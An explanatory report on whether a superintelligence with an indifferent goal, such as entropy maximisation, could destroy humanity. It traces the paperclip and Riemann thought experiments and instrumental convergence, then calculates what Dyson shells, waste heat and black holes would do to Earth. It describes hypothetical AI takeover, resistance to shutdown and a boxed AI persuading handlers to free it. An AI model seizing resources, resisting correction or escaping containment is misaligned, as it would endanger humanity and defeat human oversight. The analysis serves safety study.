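# Could a superintelligence with an indifferent goal, such as maximising entropy, destroy humanity?

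## What is an indifferent goal, and why might one be dangerous?

An indifferent goal is one defined without reference to people, either as something to protect or as something to harm. Examples include making as many paperclips as possible, computing ever more digits of pi, and raising the entropy of the universe. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become unusable. For more than twenty years, philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have used goals like these to argue that a capable enough machine could wipe out humanity without hating anyone or malfunctioning.

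The argument contains two separate claims. The first is that a machine with such a goal would take the energy, matter and living space on which people depend. The second is that such a machine is likely to exist someday. Many critics accept that the machine would be deadly but deny that it will ever exist.

### The terms

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. The scientific community can do what no single scientist could, but it does not qualify either, because its parts are not integrated tightly enough to make one intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

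An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a drastic and permanent loss short of extinction, such as a few thousand people surviving with no prospect of recovery.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal, which is how most people want money. In this report, a machine "wants" paperclips if it picks the actions it predicts will lead to paperclips, whether or not it feels anything. A chess program wants to win in the same sense.

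A goal is indifferent if its definition contains no term for human welfare or survival. Nearly all the classic examples involve maximisers, agents that always choose the available action *a* with the highest expected value E[*Q* | *a*] of some quantity *Q*, though a machine that wanted exactly one paperclip could also have an indifferent goal. For a maximiser, no amount of *Q* is enough, so a paperclip maximiser would choose a plan that yields a trillion and one paperclips over a plan that yields a trillion, whatever else differs between them. An indifferent machine would presumably still know a great deal about people, but it would treat them as it treats rivers and power stations, as things that raise or lower *Q*.

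People often cause harm without hostility. The physicist Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, points out that people do not think twice about flooding anthills to build a hydroelectric dam. The engineers have nothing against ants, but they want the valley where the ants live. A pure maximiser would, if anything, be more dangerous than the dam builders, because it has only one aim. Dam builders have aims besides electricity, and a protected species or a public inquiry occasionally saves a valley.

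### From the Riemann hypothesis to paperclips

People usually attribute the oldest version of the story to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. Someone asks a machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. The machine works out that it needs more computing power, so it turns the Earth's resources into computers.

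It is unclear where Minsky first told this story. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, qualifies its attribution to him with "possibly". Minsky (1984) gave a more general warning in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*. He wrote that the more freedom we give a servant to choose the means, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. With programs that make themselves ever more powerful, he warned, it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for their goals to come before ours.

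Firmer evidence for the part about resources comes from *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), by the engineer Drexler. He recalls a conversation from about 1990 in which Minsky, then the chair of his doctoral committee, remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might turn everything in the universe it could use into computers as a step towards that goal. Minsky also gave an everyday example of a modest goal that requires a very large project, in which an infant takes on the enormous task of learning a language as a subgoal of getting a drink of water.

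Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, analysed the Riemann machine more carefully in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). In the version he discusses, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter rearranged to do nothing but compute, and exterminates humanity in the process. He saw two ways this could happen.

If the machine's final goal is to serve people, and it pursues the proof only because someone asked for it, then killing that person is a mistake by the machine's own standard. Yudkowsky was not very worried about this kind of mistake, because a machine intelligent enough to rebuild the solar system would notice it, and smaller mistakes of the same kind would appear in the laboratory first.

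But suppose the proof is the machine's *only* final goal, so that there is no blunder for it to notice. The programmer wanted the proof so that somebody could read it, and would not have killed six billion people (the population at the time) to get it, but the machine was given none of this context. It treats as an end what the programmer wanted only as a means, which is how an indifferent goal could arise from a sensible wish.

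Paperclips entered the literature two years later, when Bostrom used them in two examples in his paper. The first shows that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist with all its might any attempt to change it. (The claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal was later named the orthogonality thesis.) The second example describes an accident in which well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine starts turning first the Earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories.

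Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer*, a wiki entry on the same thought experiment under a newer name, credits Yudkowsky with the earliest mention, on a mailing list. It also explains that the example is silly so that readers can focus on the structure of the argument. Nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser, and paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, carry no emotional charge. But because the example is silly, many people took the moral to be that we should be careful what we ask for. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a machine that ends up with a goal nobody gave it.

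"The Basic AI Drives" (2008), a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, opens with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro argues that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. His later post *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the resource drive to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, then you should try to get more resources. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal, such as finding prime numbers or making paperclips, and the general thesis is now called instrumental convergence.

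### Tegmark's argument: definable but not desirable

Tegmark (2014) introduced entropy into this discussion in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. He was asking whether designers could give a superintelligence any goal that would both keep its meaning and keep humanity alive, not predicting that somebody would build an entropy maximiser. He came to think that nobody had yet found such a goal.

A superintelligence's final goal is hard to define because it would have to cover the entire future of life in the universe. Ordinary AI systems can have clear final goals because their tasks are short and their settings known, such as winning a game or driving to an address. Tegmark argues that, strictly speaking, a fully defined goal would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time. But it is unclear in physics whether time has an end, and if the machine reached the arrangement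 earlier, the arrangement would typically not last.

A goal stated in everyday language can also become undefined as the machine learns. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It first encourages compassion and church attendance. Later it gains a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there is no such thing as a soul, which leaves its goal undefined. Tegmark sees the same danger in "good", "happy" and "meaningful", words that trace back to the preferences evolution happened to give one species.

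One could try to define a goal without relying on words by giving every possible arrangement of particles a goodness score. There are more than a googolplex of these arrangements (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros), and the vast majority are strange cosmic scenes without stars, planets or people. Humans have no experience of such scenes, so it is unclear whose judgement could determine the scores.

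Some quantities do have rigorous definitions in terms of particles, and entropy is Tegmark's opening example. A closed physical system, left to itself, evolves so as to maximise its entropy. He rejects it as a goal immediately: in the absence of gravity the process ends in heat death, a state in which everything is uniform and nothing changes any more, and hardly anyone would want an AI to strive for that. He then lists other quantities that a machine could strive to maximise and that look likely to be definable:

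- the fraction of all matter that takes the form of one particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli* bacteria, by analogy with evolutionary fitness;
- "causal entropy", a stand-in for the future opportunities open to a system, which Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed as the hallmark of intelligence;
- the AI's own ability to predict the future, in the spirit of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent;
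- the computational capacity of the universe;
- the amount of consciousness in the universe, which Giulio Tononi has argued corresponds to a quantity called integrated information.

Only the quantity about organisms refers to humans, and it would be high in a universe full of human bodies, whatever their condition. Tegmark thinks consciousness has the best claim to be special, because on most reasonable definitions of meaning, a universe without consciousness has no meaning. But he doubts that more consciousness is always better, and asks whether ten billion people in unbearable suffering would be better than nine billion happy people.

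Programmers can currently guarantee that a goal will stay well defined as a machine grows more intelligent only if they define it purely in physical quantities. There is no reason to believe that such a goal would secure human survival. Humans are a historical accident and do not appear to be the optimal solution to any well-defined problem in physics. So whichever quantity a superintelligence pursues, some arrangement of matter without us will do better than the present one, and the machine could improve its results by eliminating us.

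The claim that humans are not optimal is very plausible, since it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the arrangement of matter that maximised computation, or entropy, included us. The claim about definability is shakier, because physical concepts can also turn out to refer to nothing, as souls did in Tegmark's story. Chemists of the 1780s took heat to be a weightless fluid, caloric, so a machine built then to accumulate caloric would have had a scientifically respectable goal that later proved undefined. Even the entropy of a closed system, in the coarse-grained form that Tegmark has in mind, depends on which large-scale features one chooses to track. The argument therefore supports little more than the claim that physical goals are less likely to become undefined than goals about souls.

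Even if a goal is well defined, a machine won't necessarily have it. Many agents, including people, manage with vague goals, and a superintelligence might too. Tegmark describes a dilemma for designers, who cannot exactly define the goals they want and should not want the goals they can define exactly. A designer could respond by settling for an inexact goal or by building nothing, and either would be less strange than choosing entropy.

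Finally, even if some arrangement without humans scores higher, removing humans may not be worth the machine's effort. That depends on what the machine would gain from the things people use, and on whether it has any reason to leave people alone. These steps are easy to miss when the argument is told as a story.

### The case in five premises

1. A superintelligence has an indifferent final goal.
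2. More resources always allow it to achieve more of that goal.
3. Those resources include what humans need in order to live.
4. The machine has no sufficient reason to spare them.
5. The machine is able to take them.

Therefore it takes them, and humanity dies out or survives only in some permanently ruined condition.

Premises 2 to 4 concern what such a machine would do, and only premise 1 concerns whether it will exist. Without premise 1, the argument supports only the claim that a superintelligence would destroy us *if* it had a goal of this kind, rather than a forecast that this will happen. The chance of disaster by this route is the chance that premise 1 is true multiplied by the chance that the others hold if it is. To illustrate with invented numbers, someone who is 90 per cent sure of how the machine would behave, but thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it will ever exist,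 should put the risk at a little under one in a thousand.

Early authors were already divided along this line. In 2001, Yudkowsky had no doubt about what a machine would do if its sole final goal were to solve the Riemann hypothesis, but he thought its builders would have to show "sheer gibbering stupidity" to give it that goal. Minsky, according to the biographical article *Marvin Minsky* (2021), found such scenarios "hard to take seriously" because he was confident that people would test an AI at length before deploying it. Testing, if it works, keeps such a machine from being released, but it does not show that the machine would be harmless if released.

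Premise 2 is true of machines that maximise paperclips or computation, but not of every indifferent goal. Yudkowsky notes an exception for a "once-off" goal, which no later event can undo once the machine has fulfilled it. After that, the machine has no further use even for its own existence. Premise 3 seems to assume less than premise 2. People need sunlight, water, metals, land and a narrow range of temperatures, and their bodies are made of ordinary atoms, so a machine that has a use for matter and energy in general has a use for these.

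An indifferent goal gives a superintelligence no reason to spare people for their own sake. Yudkowsky concedes that the gain from converting the whole solar system may be extremely small, but a maximiser will still prefer to convert it if its goal gives no weight to the way things are now. It could still have instrumental reasons for restraint: people might be useful to it or dangerous to attack, or displacing them might take more resources than their share of the planet would provide. Premise 4 is that no such reason is "sufficient". Establishing this takes more argument than observing that the machine does not care about people.

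Premise 5 is true by definition here, because "superintelligence" is taken to include the ability to seize a planet. Bostrom defined superintelligence by intellect and inferred power from it. He thought that superior planning and new technology, including weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power", would quite possibly leave the first superintelligence without a rival, and that one confined to an isolated computer with a text terminal might talk its handlers into releasing it. That inference can be disputed, since being clever is different from being able to seize a planet. Including the ability in the definition separates the dispute about power from the dispute about goals, so a reader who doubts that any machine could become so powerful can still ask what one with an indifferent goal would do if it did.

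## What would an entropy-maximising machine do to the Earth and the Sun?

A superintelligence whose only goal is to maximise entropy would act differently depending on what "maximise" means. If it means raising entropy as fast as possible, the machine would spread matter around the Sun in thin, cold sheets. A machine aiming for the largest possible total, however long that took, would eventually pack matter into black holes.

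### What entropy counts

If you keep shaking a tray of a hundred coins, the number of heads will drift towards fifty and stay near it, because nearly all the possible arrangements have close to fifty heads. Only one arrangement has a hundred heads, while about 10<sup>29</sup> have exactly fifty.

The nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann made this idea the basis of entropy. In his formula *S* = *k* ln *W*, *S* is the entropy, *W* is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit a system's large-scale description, and *k* is a constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. (Kelvins are degrees above absolute zero.) When two systems are combined, their numbers of arrangements multiply, and the logarithm makes their entropies add. The causal entropy on Tegmark's list is a different quantity, so maximising it would be a different goal.

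We can calculate a change in entropy from heat and temperature, without counting microscopic arrangements. When a body at temperature *T* absorbs a small amount of heat *Q*, its entropy rises by *Q*/*T*, and when it gives off the same heat, its entropy falls by that amount. If a cup of coffee at 350 K passes 1,000 joules to a room at 290 K, the coffee loses 2.86 joules per kelvin of entropy and the room gains 3.45, so total entropy rises by 0.59 joules per kelvin.

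For a steady flow of *P* watts from a hot source to a cold sink, the rate of production is

*P* × (1/*T*<sub>cold</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>hot</sub>).

So a machine can raise the rate by moving more power, or by dumping the heat somewhere colder. (For radiation, the exact expression multiplies both terms by 4/3, which leaves the comparisons below unchanged.)

### As fast as possible

The Earth already produces a lot of entropy. Figures in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) imply that 1.73 × 10<sup>17</sup> W of sunlight strikes the planet, which reflects about 30 per cent of it. The Earth absorbs the remaining 1.21 × 10<sup>17</sup> W, which left the Sun's surface at about 5,770 K, and radiates the same power back to space as infrared at about 255 K. The formula gives an entropy production rate of 4.55 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts per kelvin. The Earth emits roughly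 twenty lower-energy photons for every photon of sunlight it absorbs.

A machine limited to the sunlight that falls on the Earth could improve on this by about 30 per cent by making the planet perfectly black. But a black Earth would absorb more power and have to be hotter to radiate it away. The energy balance in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) implies that the average surface temperature would rise by about 27 K if the atmosphere stayed as it is. The paper cites work suggesting that a rise of 12 K could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans.

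A machine that could leave the planet would have far more to gain elsewhere than from that 30 per cent, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> W in total. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation might surround its star with collectors. In practice these would be a swarm of separate satellites, since a rigid shell would be unstable. If the swarm caught all the light and radiated it away at 300 K, it would produce entropy at 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts per kelvin, over two billion times the Earth's present rate.

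| Arrangement | Power absorbed (W) | Radiates at | Entropy production (W/K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth today | 1.21 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 255 K | 4.55 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Earth, perfectly black | 1.73 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 278 K | 5.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Shell just beyond Mars | 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 300 K | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Shell at 170 times the Earth's distance from the Sun | 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 30 K | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

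A shell radiating the Sun's whole output at 300 K needs a radius of about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, just outside the orbit of Mars. Halving the temperature doubles the entropy produced but requires four times the radius and sixteen times the area. A machine that wanted the highest rate of entropy production would therefore keep enlarging its shell until it ran out of material. The Earth's mass, spread over the 300 K shell, comes to about 7 kilograms per square metre. The mass of all the planets, spread over a 30 K shell, comes to about 0.3 kilograms per square metre, most of it hydrogen and helium. The machine would therefore have a use for the Earth's rock and metal in building radiators, though it would have no particular use for them if it needed only energy.

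Designers of giant computers face a trade-off between cooling and communication speed. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, observes that a compact computer is easy to supply with energy but hard to cool, while a spread-out one is easy to cool but signals take longer to cross it. An entropy maximiser would face less of this trade-off, because it aims to produce heat and only the small part of it that does the planning would need to be compact.

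### What the shell does to daylight

The effect on the Earth depends on which side of the shell the Earth is on.

Early in construction, the Earth would probably be outside the swarm of solar collectors. A collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun catches nearly seven times as much light per square metre as one at the Earth's distance, so a machine building quickly would start close to the Sun. Days on Earth would get darker as the swarm thickened, and there would be no daylight once it completely surrounded the Sun.

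Whether the Earth would then freeze depends on where the swarm sends its waste heat. The swarm has to radiate away all the energy it absorbs. If it radiates evenly in all directions, the Earth receives as much power as before, but as infrared from an object at several hundred kelvins. The planet might remain fairly mild, but nearly all food production would stop because plants cannot use infrared for photosynthesis. If the swarm directed its waste heat away from the Earth, the planet would freeze.

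The finished 300 K shell would enclose the Earth, and daylight would return. But the Earth would no longer lose heat to a sky at 2.7 K, because the shell would surround it at 300 K. The shell would add about 460 watts per square metre to the 240 that the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and the planet would have to warm to at least 333 K (60 °C) before it lost as much heat as it gained. In climate models that Balbi and Lingam cite, a "moist greenhouse", in which a planet can lose much of its water, starts at around 330 K.

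The larger shell would do the Earth less harm. At 30 K, its walls would add a negligible twentieth of a watt per square metre. The machine would also lose nothing by letting sunlight fall on the Earth, since the Earth would re-emit the energy it absorbed as infrared, which the shell would catch. So a machine that had already built the largest shell it could would have no reason to darken the Earth. But it would still have a use for the Earth as building material, and its earlier, smaller shells would have killed most people long before. Whether the Earth's tiny share of light and matter would be worth taking is a separate question.

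All this assumes that the machine plans ahead. If it maximised only the rate of entropy production over the next minute, it would burn whatever was within reach and never build anything, because building takes longer than a minute. A machine that maximised the average rate over the next ten thousand years would have good reason to spend the first few centuries on construction.

### Waste heat before the shell

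A machine that starts on Earth would presumably build industry here first. Nearly all the energy that industry uses becomes heat, and the planet can lose the extra heat only by getting warmer. A machine with a different goal, such as computing digits of pi in a very large data centre, would warm the planet just as much per joule.

Human energy use is about 633 exajoules a year, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> W. Averaged over the Earth's surface, this comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, which Balbi and Lingam compare with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases that people have added. So waste heat is now a trivial cause of global warming. Their formula for a larger flow of waste heat *q*, in watts per square metre, is

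Δ*T*/*T*<sub>0</sub> = [1 + 4*q*/((1 − *A*)*S*)]<sup>1/4</sup> − 1,

where *T*<sub>0</sub> is the present surface temperature of 288 K, *A* is the fraction of sunlight the Earth reflects, and *S* is the 1,360 watts per square metre that arrive from the Sun. It is a simple formula, but when they applied it to a projection for the United States and western Europe in 2100 it gave a warming of 0.36 K, against 0.44 to 0.54 K in detailed climate simulations.

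Nine doublings of present energy use give 20 watts per square metre and about 6 K of warming. A study cited by Balbi and Lingam found that a rapid rise of this size might cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Ten doublings give 40 watts per square metre and between 11 and 12 K of warming, close to Balbi and Lingam's threshold for placental mammals. Twelve doublings bring the average surface temperature to within a few degrees of the moist greenhouse threshold. These figures leave out feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in the warmer air, so the true warming would probably be greater.

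Nachtrieb and Smith's "Kelvin limit" is the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water. They put it at about fourteen doublings. Their calculation appears to start from 255 K, the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space, but starting from the actual surface temperature gives nearly the same result, about 13.4.

Their date is a more serious problem. They reach the Kelvin limit in 67 years by assuming that all human energy use grows by 15 per cent a year from the first year. That is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, which made up only 1.5 per cent of the world total in 2024. If the same growth starts from AI's own share, the limit arrives after a little over a century. They also list several things that might slow the growth much earlier, including energy prices and better hardware.

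A superintelligence need not grow at 15 per cent a year, or at any other rate taken from human economies. The number of doublings needed to produce a given amount of warming would be the same at any growth rate, because it depends on the Earth's heat balance. Ten doublings would take a decade if factories that built more factories doubled their energy use every year, and two centuries if they doubled it every twenty years.

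*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) makes a similar argument without giving a number for the limit. Zhu and Zhu expect AI to save more heat than it produces at first, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships. But they think that once autonomous systems run most production, those systems could expand far beyond the present human economy and overheat the planet. In their account, this doesn't require a strange goal, because lower costs create more demand, which creates more heat. They recommend using AI's savings to keep total heat production at or below today's level.

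They also assume that computing on solar or wind power is thermally safe because it only redirects energy that had already arrived from the Sun, but this is not true in general for solar power. Balbi and Lingam point out that an efficient panel absorbs light that the ground would partly have reflected. A perfectly black panel on average terrain adds heat equal to about 30 per cent of the power it collects, which is much less than a reactor adds but still substantial. Covering the whole planet with such panels would again produce the black Earth, 27 K warmer.

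In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), Zhu and Zhu estimate a limit only six and a half years away. They divide the heat needed to warm the climate by another 0.3 °C by the rate at which the Earth is now gaining heat, 1.36 watts per square metre. Their estimate has little to do with machines, because greenhouse gases and cleaner air cause nearly all of that gain, as they partly acknowledge. Direct waste heat at its present level would take about 220 years to supply the same amount of heat.

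A machine could not boil the oceans with the sunlight that falls on the Earth, but it might with fusion. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in seawater, a heavy form of hydrogen, could release 1.6 × 10<sup>31</sup> joules. At the Kelvin limit, this would last for over two million years. The Sun gives off more energy than that in twelve hours, so a machine that could work in space would have little reason to spend long extracting deuterium.

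A machine would have its own reasons to avoid boiling the oceans, since its equipment has to stay cool. But electronics can work at 60 °C, which is too hot for people to live in, so the machine could keep its hardware cool enough and still make the planet deadly for people.

### As much as possible in the end

The uniform heat death that Tegmark described assumes that gravity is absent. A gas in a box spreads out evenly, but a large enough cloud of gas in space collapses into clumps under its own gravity and gives off heat as it contracts. The gas loses entropy, but the heat adds more entropy to the surroundings, so the total rises.

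Black holes are the extreme case. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, use the standard formula for a black hole that does not rotate:

*S* = 4π*kGM*<sup>2</sup>/(*ħc*).

Here *M* is the hole's mass, *G* is the gravitational constant, *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. For a hole with the mass of the Sun, this gives an entropy of about 10<sup>77</sup> *k*. If the machine instead built its 300 K shell and ran it for the roughly five billion years that the Sun has left at its present brightness, the sunlight would yield about 10<sup>64</sup> *k*, a ten-trillionth as much.

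Burning the Sun more efficiently would still produce far less entropy than the black hole. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, consider turning the mass of a planetary system into energy and releasing it at 2.73 K, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. For one solar mass they get about 7 × 10<sup>69</sup> bits, or 5 × 10<sup>69</sup> *k*, which is about one twenty-millionth of the black hole's entropy.

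A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so merging black holes can increase their total entropy. Two that merge have up to twice the entropy they had separately, and a thousand have up to a thousand times as much. A patient maximiser would therefore favour a few large black holes over many small ones. The black hole at the centre of our Galaxy has a mass of about 4.3 million Suns. Adding the Sun to it would create nearly nine million times as much entropy as turning the Sun into a black hole where it is. Dropping in the Earth alone would create about 25 times the entropy of a solar-mass black hole.

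By the same calculation, a person who gives off 100 watts for eighty years produces about 6 × 10<sup>31</sup> *k* of entropy. The matter in a 70-kilogram body would produce about 3 × 10<sup>55</sup> *k* if it fell into the black hole at the centre of the Galaxy. An entropy-maximising machine could therefore produce far more entropy from a person's atoms than the person could by living.

These figures cover what physics permits, not the engineering. The Sun is too light to collapse into a black hole by itself. In Egan and Lineweaver's account, only stars that begin with more than about 25 times its mass do so. The machine would have to move the Sun some 26,000 light-years to bring it to the centre of the Galaxy, and nobody knows whether this could be done without using too many resources. But the machine can wait a hundred million years if waiting increases total entropy, and even a low chance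 of a gain of nine million may be worth a great deal to it.

Black holes are so effective at producing entropy because, in thermodynamic terms, they are extremely cold. A solar-mass hole has a temperature of about six hundred-millionths of a kelvin, and the entropy gained is the energy added divided by the temperature. Dropping one kilogram of matter per second into such a hole produces about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts per kelvin, more than the 300 K shell gets from the entire Sun. A machine maximising the speed of entropy production would therefore want a black hole as much as one maximising the total, if it could reach one. The nearest known hole is more than 1,500 light-years away, so the shell is the better plan over a thousand years, though it might be a poor one over a million.

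The universe's existing entropy has the same pattern. These are Egan and Lineweaver's main estimates for the observable universe, and one for the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which events happening now can never affect us.

| Component | Entropy (in units of *k*) |
|---|---|
| Stars | 9.5 × 10<sup>80</sup> |
| Gas between stars and galaxies | 7.1 × 10<sup>81</sup> |
| Relic neutrinos | 5.2 × 10<sup>89</sup> |
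| Photons | 5.4 × 10<sup>89</sup> |
| Black holes left by stars | 5.9 × 10<sup>97</sup> |
| Supermassive black holes | 3.1 × 10<sup>104</sup> |
| Cosmic event horizon | 2.6 × 10<sup>122</sup> |

The black hole at the centre of our Galaxy alone has more entropy than all the photons in the observable universe. Egan and Lineweaver's estimate for the entropy of supermassive black holes is uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. An error of that size would not change the machine's plans, because the next largest component is millions of times smaller.

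Black holes evaporate into radiation in about 10<sup>80</sup> seconds for those left by stars and 10<sup>110</sup> seconds for supermassive ones. The radiation carries at least as much entropy as the hole loses, so the machine would keep the entropy it had gained.

### Wouldn't entropy rise anyway?

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from tiny fluctuations, and in practice it nearly always rises. An entropy maximiser might therefore seem to have no need to act, since entropy would rise even if it switched itself off.

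But the second law does not determine how fast entropy rises, or guarantee that a system ever reaches its maximum entropy. Books can sit in oxygen for centuries without burning, though the ashes and warm gases would have far more entropy. Deuterium has been in the sea for billions of years without fusing. In both cases a barrier keeps the system from reaching a state of higher entropy, and a machine could overcome it, much as a match does when it sets fire to a book. This answers the objection for a machine designed to raise entropy quickly. The Sun will shine with or without a shell around it, but without one most of its light will travel through space for billions of years at its original temperature, producing very little entropy.

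A machine maximising total entropy can also produce more than nature would, by gathering a galaxy's stars into a single black hole. In nature, many stars remain outside black holes as burnt-out remnants, and encounters throw others out of their galaxies. A black hole of a hundred billion solar masses would have an entropy of about 10<sup>99</sup> *k*, some five hundred million times that of our Galaxy's central black hole today.

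Delay would also reduce the amount of matter the machine could reach, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The observable universe extends about 47 billion light-years in every direction, but Egan and Lineweaver put the event horizon at 15.7 billion light-years. Even a craft that left today at the speed of light could never reach a galaxy now beyond that distance. Less than 4 per cent of the volume of the observable universe is therefore still within reach, and each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of what remains. The machine might wait a long time to harvest matter, but it would have reason to set off early.

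The objection succeeds against one version of the goal, which is to maximise only the universe's final entropy, counting its event horizon. Egan and Lineweaver calculate entropy in two ways. One follows a fixed collection of matter as the universe expands and leaves out the horizon, while the other adds up the entropy of the horizon and everything inside it. In the second, nearly all the entropy already belongs to the horizon, which will grow slightly and then level off. Black holes will cross it or evaporate, and the total will approach the same final value whatever anyone does in the meantime. The second law therefore makes a machine with this goal redundant, and nothing it could do to the Earth would help. This depends on dark energy, which causes the expansion to accelerate, staying constant for ever. Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*,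 note that if dark energy decayed, there might be no such horizon.

### Whose entropy?

A designer who typed "maximise entropy" would probably not have chosen between these two accounts, or known there was a choice. This counts against Tegmark's claim that physical goals are sure to stay well defined.

A system's entropy depends on how it is described, because *W* in Boltzmann's formula counts the microscopic arrangements that fit a chosen large-scale description. Suppose a partition separates neon-20 in the left half of a box from neon-22 in the right half, and someone removes it. A chemist who cannot tell the isotopes apart records no change in entropy, while a chemist with a mass spectrometer sees two gases mix and records an increase of *k* ln 2 per atom. Both are correct, because they group the same microscopic arrangements differently.

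Tegmark's coarse-grained entropy depends on how microscopic states are grouped. A complete microscopic description requires no grouping, but the resulting fine-grained entropy never changes in a closed system. Every plan would then leave the universe as a whole with the same entropy, so the machine would have no reason to prefer one plan to another.

Alternatively, the goal could use whatever grouping matches what the machine can observe. The machine could then easily raise "entropy" by destroying its instruments, because the fewer arrangements it can tell apart, the more of them fit what it sees. To prevent this, a designer would have to write a particular grouping into the goal, in terms that will still apply after future discoveries in physics.

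For ordinary heat on the Earth, the choice of grouping hardly matters. Two physicists may disagree about how to treat isotopes, but any grouping that tracks temperature, pressure and chemical composition gives practically the same entropy increase for turning sunlight into infrared. The estimates for the shell and the lethal black Earth therefore don't depend on finer distinctions.

Egan and Lineweaver write that the entropy of a general gravitational field is "still not known". The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed tying it to one part of the curvature of space and time, but there is no settled formula. Egan and Lineweaver include gravity only in two extreme cases, black holes and a thermal background of gravitational waves. Profumo and colleagues say that no current definition of entropy is general enough to compare all the contents of the universe, partly because the right level of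 coarse-graining is unknown in many cases. They admit that past studies have relied on some "hand-waving". Under extreme assumptions about unseen particles, their estimate for dark matter is up to a million times the estimate for the event horizon.

The goal of maximising entropy is clearest for warm objects, but they hold little entropy by cosmic standards. Almost all entropy is associated with gravity and horizons, where the goal is least clear.

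A machine unsure which entropy it should maximise might study the question before acting, which could give people some time. But suppose it spreads its confidence over several definitions and compares plans by their expected results. Under some definitions, such as fine-grained entropy or the final value with the horizon included, nothing the machine does makes any difference. Those definitions give every plan the same score, so they don't affect its choice. It would choose according to the rest, and under most of them it is worth enclosing the Sun and taking the Earth apart.

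## Why would a goal that never mentions humans harm them?

A machine with an indifferent goal would harm people mainly by using things they need. A square kilometre of good land can grow wheat or hold solar collectors, and a machine whose goal depends only on the collectors has no reason to keep the wheat.

### One budget, two uses

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of competition mathematically. A person in the model cares about several features of the world, such as food and electricity, but can change them only through a robot. The robot's objective counts only some of these features. All the features draw on one limited budget, so once it runs out, the robot can raise one feature only by lowering another. The robot keeps adjusting the world to raise its score, which eventually gets arbitrarily close to the highest the budget allows.

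Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of those features slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature in the objective, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Suppose a plain of 100 square kilometres has 90 of farmland and 10 of energy collectors. People need both food and power, so let their welfare be the area of farmland multiplied by the area of collectors, which is zero when either is missing. The machine's score counts only the area of collectors.

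| Farmland (km²) | Collectors (km²) | Machine's score | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 900 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 900 |
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The first forty conversions help people, so anyone judging the machine by its early results would call it a success. After that, welfare falls. It is back to its starting level when 10 square kilometres of farmland remain, and people starve once the last field is converted. The machine has no reason to stop, because the last field adds as much to its score as the first.

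Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only two of these into the objective. Whichever two they choose, the total value eventually falls below its starting level.

Both examples are milder than an entropy or paperclip goal would be, because people value electricity and advertising revenue, while hardly anyone values entropy. If welfare on the plain depended only on farmland, even the first conversion would reduce it.

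### When the result fails

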